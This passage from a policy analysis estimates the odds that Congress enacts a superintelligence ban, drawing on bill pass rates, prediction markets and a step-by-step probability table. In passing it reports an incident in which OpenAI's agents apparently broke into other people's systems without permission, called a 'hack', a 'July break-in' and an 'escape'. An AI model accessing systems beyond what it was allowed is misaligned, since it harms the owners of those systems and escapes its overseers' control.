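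On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's existing computer-access law, asking a court to bar the company's agents from accessing other people's systems without permission. At a Senate hearing the next day, Hawley argued that AI companies should pay for the damage their systems cause (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear.

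Voluntary rules can also take pressure off Congress. In the 1970s, many people feared that recombinant DNA technology, which combines genes from different organisms, would create dangerous microbes. Scientists drew up safety guidelines at a conference in 1975, and the National Institutes of Health issued its own the next year. Members of Congress introduced at least 14 bills, but none became law, according to Spivak and colleagues. By 1978 scientists had used the technique to make human insulin, so a strict law would have threatened a valuable medicine.

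Trump's accord with AI companies and new medicines developed with AI could have a similar effect. But nobody can enforce the accord, whereas laboratories that broke the 1976 guidelines could lose their federal grants. Another serious escape would therefore discredit the accord more easily.

### How often bills become law

About 2% of bills become law. The 117th Congress enacted 362 laws from a little over 15,000 bills and joint resolutions, and the 118th enacted 274 from roughly 16,000. That rate is too high for a ban because many of the successful bills are uncontroversial, such as those naming post offices. But it doesn't count proposals that become law after Congress copies them into larger bills.

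Bans on new technology have a worse record. None of the seven bills from 1997 and 1998 to prohibit cloning became law, nor did any later ones. Spending bills passed much more often. Spivak and colleagues counted roughly 120 stem cell measures from 1998 to 2015, of which 22 passed, including 15 spending bills with the Dickey-Wicker rider.

Most bills fail, whether they have few cosponsors or many. All 16 recombinant DNA measures that Spivak and colleagues list failed, including nine with no cosponsors and two with 23 each. Political scientists Rick Wilson and Cheryl Young found in 1997 that cosponsors had at most a modest effect on a bill's progress. Cosponsors mostly reveal support that already exists. The Sanders-Casar bill's lack of any known Republican supporter is therefore a worse sign than its small number of sponsors, because it makes the 60-vote threshold in the Senate harder to reach.

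### Prediction markets and analysts

Prediction markets let people bet on events, and the price of a bet gives a rough probability. The most relevant market has been Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, in which a law would count if it forbade "the creation or release of specific AI systems or models" or limited how developers train AI. A superintelligence ban would easily qualify, but so would several much weaker laws.

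The prediction market price for the US enacting an AI safety bill before 2027 was 27% on 25 April 2026 (Orrery, *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*) and 13% on 30 May (Miller, 2026, *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027*). Polymarket's version of the question for 2025 resolved to "no" (Orrery, *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?*).

A similar Kalshi market put the chance of AI regulation becoming law by 1 January 2027 at 32%, according to Solflare's undated page *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* The market's rules also counted restrictions on particular uses of large language models, such as dealing with customers, which may partly explain the higher price.

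These prices are weak evidence about the next Congress. The two dated Polymarket figures come from before the July break-in and the November election, and both markets close before the new members could pass anything. A small bet could also move the Polymarket price, because people had traded only about $99,000 on the question by the end of May, and offers totaled about $12,500 in April. Still, a ban cannot be more likely than the broad category that includes it. Anyone who accepted the 13% figure in May should have put the chance of a ban by the end of 2026 well below that.

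Ed Mills of Raymond James was more optimistic about AI legislation in general. "The probability of legislation is much higher than people anticipate," he said just after the election, according to Claims Journal. He gave no number, and the same report said that any AI legislation would face steep odds while Trump remains President. Both statements could be true if most people expected almost nothing to pass.

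### A rough estimate for the 120th Congress

Multiplying the chances of each step gives a rough estimate of how likely a ban is to become law by 3 January 2029. The estimate is for a ban on superintelligence only, without the precursor clause. The percentages below are illustrative judgments based on the vote counts and precedents, and another reader could reasonably choose different ones.

| Step | Low | Central | High | Overall chance if only this step rises from central to high |
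|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders agree to bring a ban to the floor | 10% | 25% | 50% | 0.45% |
| The House passes it | 40% | 60% | 80% | 0.30% |
| The Senate ends debate and passes it | 5% | 15% | 35% | 0.53% |
| Trump accepts it or Congress overrides him | 3% | 10% | 30% | 0.68% |
| All four | 0.006% | 0.2% | 4.2% | |

The central estimate is 0.25 × 0.60 × 0.15 × 0.10, or about 0.2%. The President's decision affects the result most, followed by the Senate vote. The House vote affects it least because it is already the most likely to succeed. If Trump were certain to sign a ban, the central estimate would rise tenfold, to about 2%.

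But the steps are not independent, so their probabilities can't simply be multiplied. Leaders would probably bring a ban to a vote only if they expected it to pass, and a President is more likely to accept a bill that has won many votes from his own party. A disaster would make every step more likely.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of an AI disaster much worse than the July break-in before the end of the 120th Congress. The chances for each step might then look like this:

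| Step | With a disaster | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders agree to bring a ban to the floor | 65% | 15% |
| The House passes it | 80% | 55% |
| The Senate ends debate and passes it | 35% | 10% |
| Trump accepts it or Congress overrides him | 30% | 5% |
| All four | 5.5% | 0.04% |

The weighted average for each step is the same as in the central case, but the overall chance is now about 1.1% (0.2 × 5.5% + 0.8 × 0.04%), five times as high. Nearly all of that chance comes from the possibility of a disaster. Even after a disaster, a ban would probably fail on these numbers, because Congress could pass a weaker law instead.

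The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, is a plausible text for a weaker law. It would let a federal center require companies to limit how quickly their models' capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. Unlike the Sanders-Casar bill, the draft has a Republican backer, Maloy.

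If such a bill had a 60% chance of reaching the floor, 85% of passing the House, 40% of passing the Senate and 35% of being signed by the President, its overall chance would be about 7%. That is roughly 30 times the central estimate for a ban, and correlation between the steps would raise it further. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt models almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months. If the bill became law in July 2027, they would take effect in January 2029, the month Trump's term ends. He might find it easier to sign limits that his successor would enforce.
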